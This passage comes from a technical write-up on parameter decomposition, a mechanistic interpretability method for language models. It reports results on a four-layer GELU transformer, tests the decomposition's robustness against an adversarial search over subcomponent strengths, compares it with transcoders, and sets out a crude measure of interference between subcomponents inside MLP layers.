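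Many sets of subcomponents would add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, the method looks for a set that lets the model use as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. An auxiliary network assigns every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1 and the model's predictions should hardly change. Training lowers the importances as far as possible while keeping the predictions nearly the same when the strengths vary in this way.

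It matters that the unneeded subcomponents can be off in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose that 100 of them have an importance of 0, and that 50 raise some logit by 0.1 each while the other 50 lower it by 0.1:

| What happens to the 100 subcomponents | Typical change in the logit |
|---|---|
| All stay on, or all are off | 0 |
| Each has a random strength | 0.3 |
| An adversary turns off the 50 that raise it | −5 |

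An earlier 2025 version of the method used only random strengths, and researchers applied it mainly to toy models. The 2026 version adds an adversary to search for the most damaging combination of strengths. This makes it harder for training to label a subcomponent as unneeded when it is only canceling another one.

The test also discourages memorized answers like the one in Olah's transcoder. A decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for each text and mark all the others as unneeded for that text. But the test turns some of the unneeded subcomponents partly back on, and their memorized answers then spoil the prediction.

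### A decomposed four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer GELU transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile. They decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding or unembedding. This is the closest anyone has come to a full decomposition of a small language model trained on ordinary text. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

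Predictions got somewhat worse when the model had to rely on those 205:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 |
| Needed ones on, the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 12% of its training, so the short description lacks much of what the model learned later. The decomposition is also vulnerable to an adversary. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40, making them useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can always combine many tiny accidental effects, but they expect that a better decomposition could withstand much more.

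In one of their case studies, the model predicts a closing bracket `>` after `< u , v` with a probability of 55%. A graph of 14 subcomponents reproduced this prediction with everything else off, but failed completely when an adversary could turn other subcomponents partly back on. For the weaker prediction of `>` directly after `u`, a graph that the researchers built to withstand the adversary had 162 subcomponents. Small circuits that people find by switching off the rest of a model may also leave out much of the computation.

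Individual subcomponents seem to have specific roles. When a language model had to spot the one example that didn't belong, the subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Several subcomponents in the third MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon. The researchers changed the output of one to promote "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose this example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

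### How the parts compare with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods by replacing all four MLPs at once. At equal sparsity, counted in any of three ways, their decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way. But the decomposition had been trained on the model's final predictions, while each transcoder had been trained only on its own layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final predictions as well, the decomposition's advantage disappeared.

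What remained was an advantage in reliability. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss when all four MLPs are replaced:

| Method | Tested as in training | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
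| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to do well in one particular setting, partly by compensating for one another's errors, while the subcomponents did not depend on the setting in this way. A one-layer model has no earlier transcoders with errors to compensate for, so this argument for parameter decomposition applies to two-layer models but not to GELU-1L.

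Parameter decomposition may also avoid feature splitting, in which dictionaries keep dividing features with no obvious end. When the team ran the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly every feature they had room for.

The team's second piece of evidence for this is weaker. They measured the share of features in a small dictionary that had more than one close match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in a larger one. The share was 57% for transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and 2.7% for the smallest and largest decompositions. But subcomponents rarely have close matches at all. Between two runs that differed only in their random seed, the best match for a subcomponent's write vector had an average similarity of 0.48, just below the cutoff, compared with 0.81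 for ordinary transcoders. Because subcomponents change this much from run to run, we would expect few of them to have more than one close match, whether or not they split. The steady number of subcomponents in use doesn't have this weakness, but the low similarity means different runs may divide the same weights in different ways.

Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple synthetic stories. They report that its subcomponents and the connections between them were cleaner than those in the four-layer model, as one might expect given such a narrow range of training text.

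### The subcomponents still meet at the neurons

Parameter decomposition leaves the nonlinearity unchanged. The subcomponents of W_in add up at the inputs of the original GELU neurons, and those of W_out act on the neurons' outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues still used gradients to trace connections across an MLP, so their tracing has the limits of linearization. A complete account would have to explain how the subcomponents of W_in combine at thousands of neurons. In the worst case, each subcomponent would change the effect of all the others.

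The researchers give a reason to expect something simpler. If a model stores a fact about the Eiffel Tower and a rule for adding months in the same MLP, any interaction between the two would produce errors, so training should keep them apart. To see whether it does, they estimated how strongly subcomponent c′ interferes with subcomponent c:

I(c, c′) = (Σ_i |U_ic| |U_ic′| / Σ_i U_ic²) · (Σ_t |s_ct| |s_c′t| / Σ_t s_ct²)

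The first factor compares how strongly the two subcomponents write to the same neurons i. The second compares how strongly they are active on the same tokens t, where s is a subcomponent's activation multiplied by its causal importance. For example, if each writes equally strongly to ten neurons and five of those neurons are shared, the first factor is 0.5. If each is equally active on 100 tokens and 20 of those tokens are shared, the second is 0.2. The estimate is the product, 0.1, compared with 1 for a subcomponent paired with itself.

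In the first MLP, most values were far below 1. Most of the large ones were either between subcomponents that the team had already grouped together because they tend to be needed on the same tokens, or from a few subcomponents that overlap with almost everything. If this holds up, a researcher could study the interactions in small blocks and treat the few widespread subcomponents separately. The second MLP had many more large values, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of that layer went partly wrong.

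They call the measure crude, and both high and low scores can mislead. A ReLU neuron that stays above its threshold just adds its inputs, so two subcomponents could share it and score high without interacting. Low scores may also provide little information about the neurons. Two random write vectors of equal length, each spread over all the neurons, already have a first factor of about 0.64, so dense subcomponents must score low mostly because they are active on different tokens. The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's predictions. A more direct test would compare the outputs for each pair of subcomponents with both on, only the first on, only the second on, and both off.

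In a bilinear model, no such estimate would be necessary. If W has the subcomponents U_c V_cᵀ and V has the subcomponents P_k R_kᵀ, then leaving out the small remainders, the layer's activations are exactly

Σ_c Σ_k (V_c · x)(R_k · x) · (U_c ⊙ P_k)

Each pair of subcomponents contributes the product of two readings, multiplied by a fixed vector. Multiplying that vector by W_out would show what the pair adds to the residual stream. In a one-layer model, multiplying the result by W_U would show what the pair adds to the logits.
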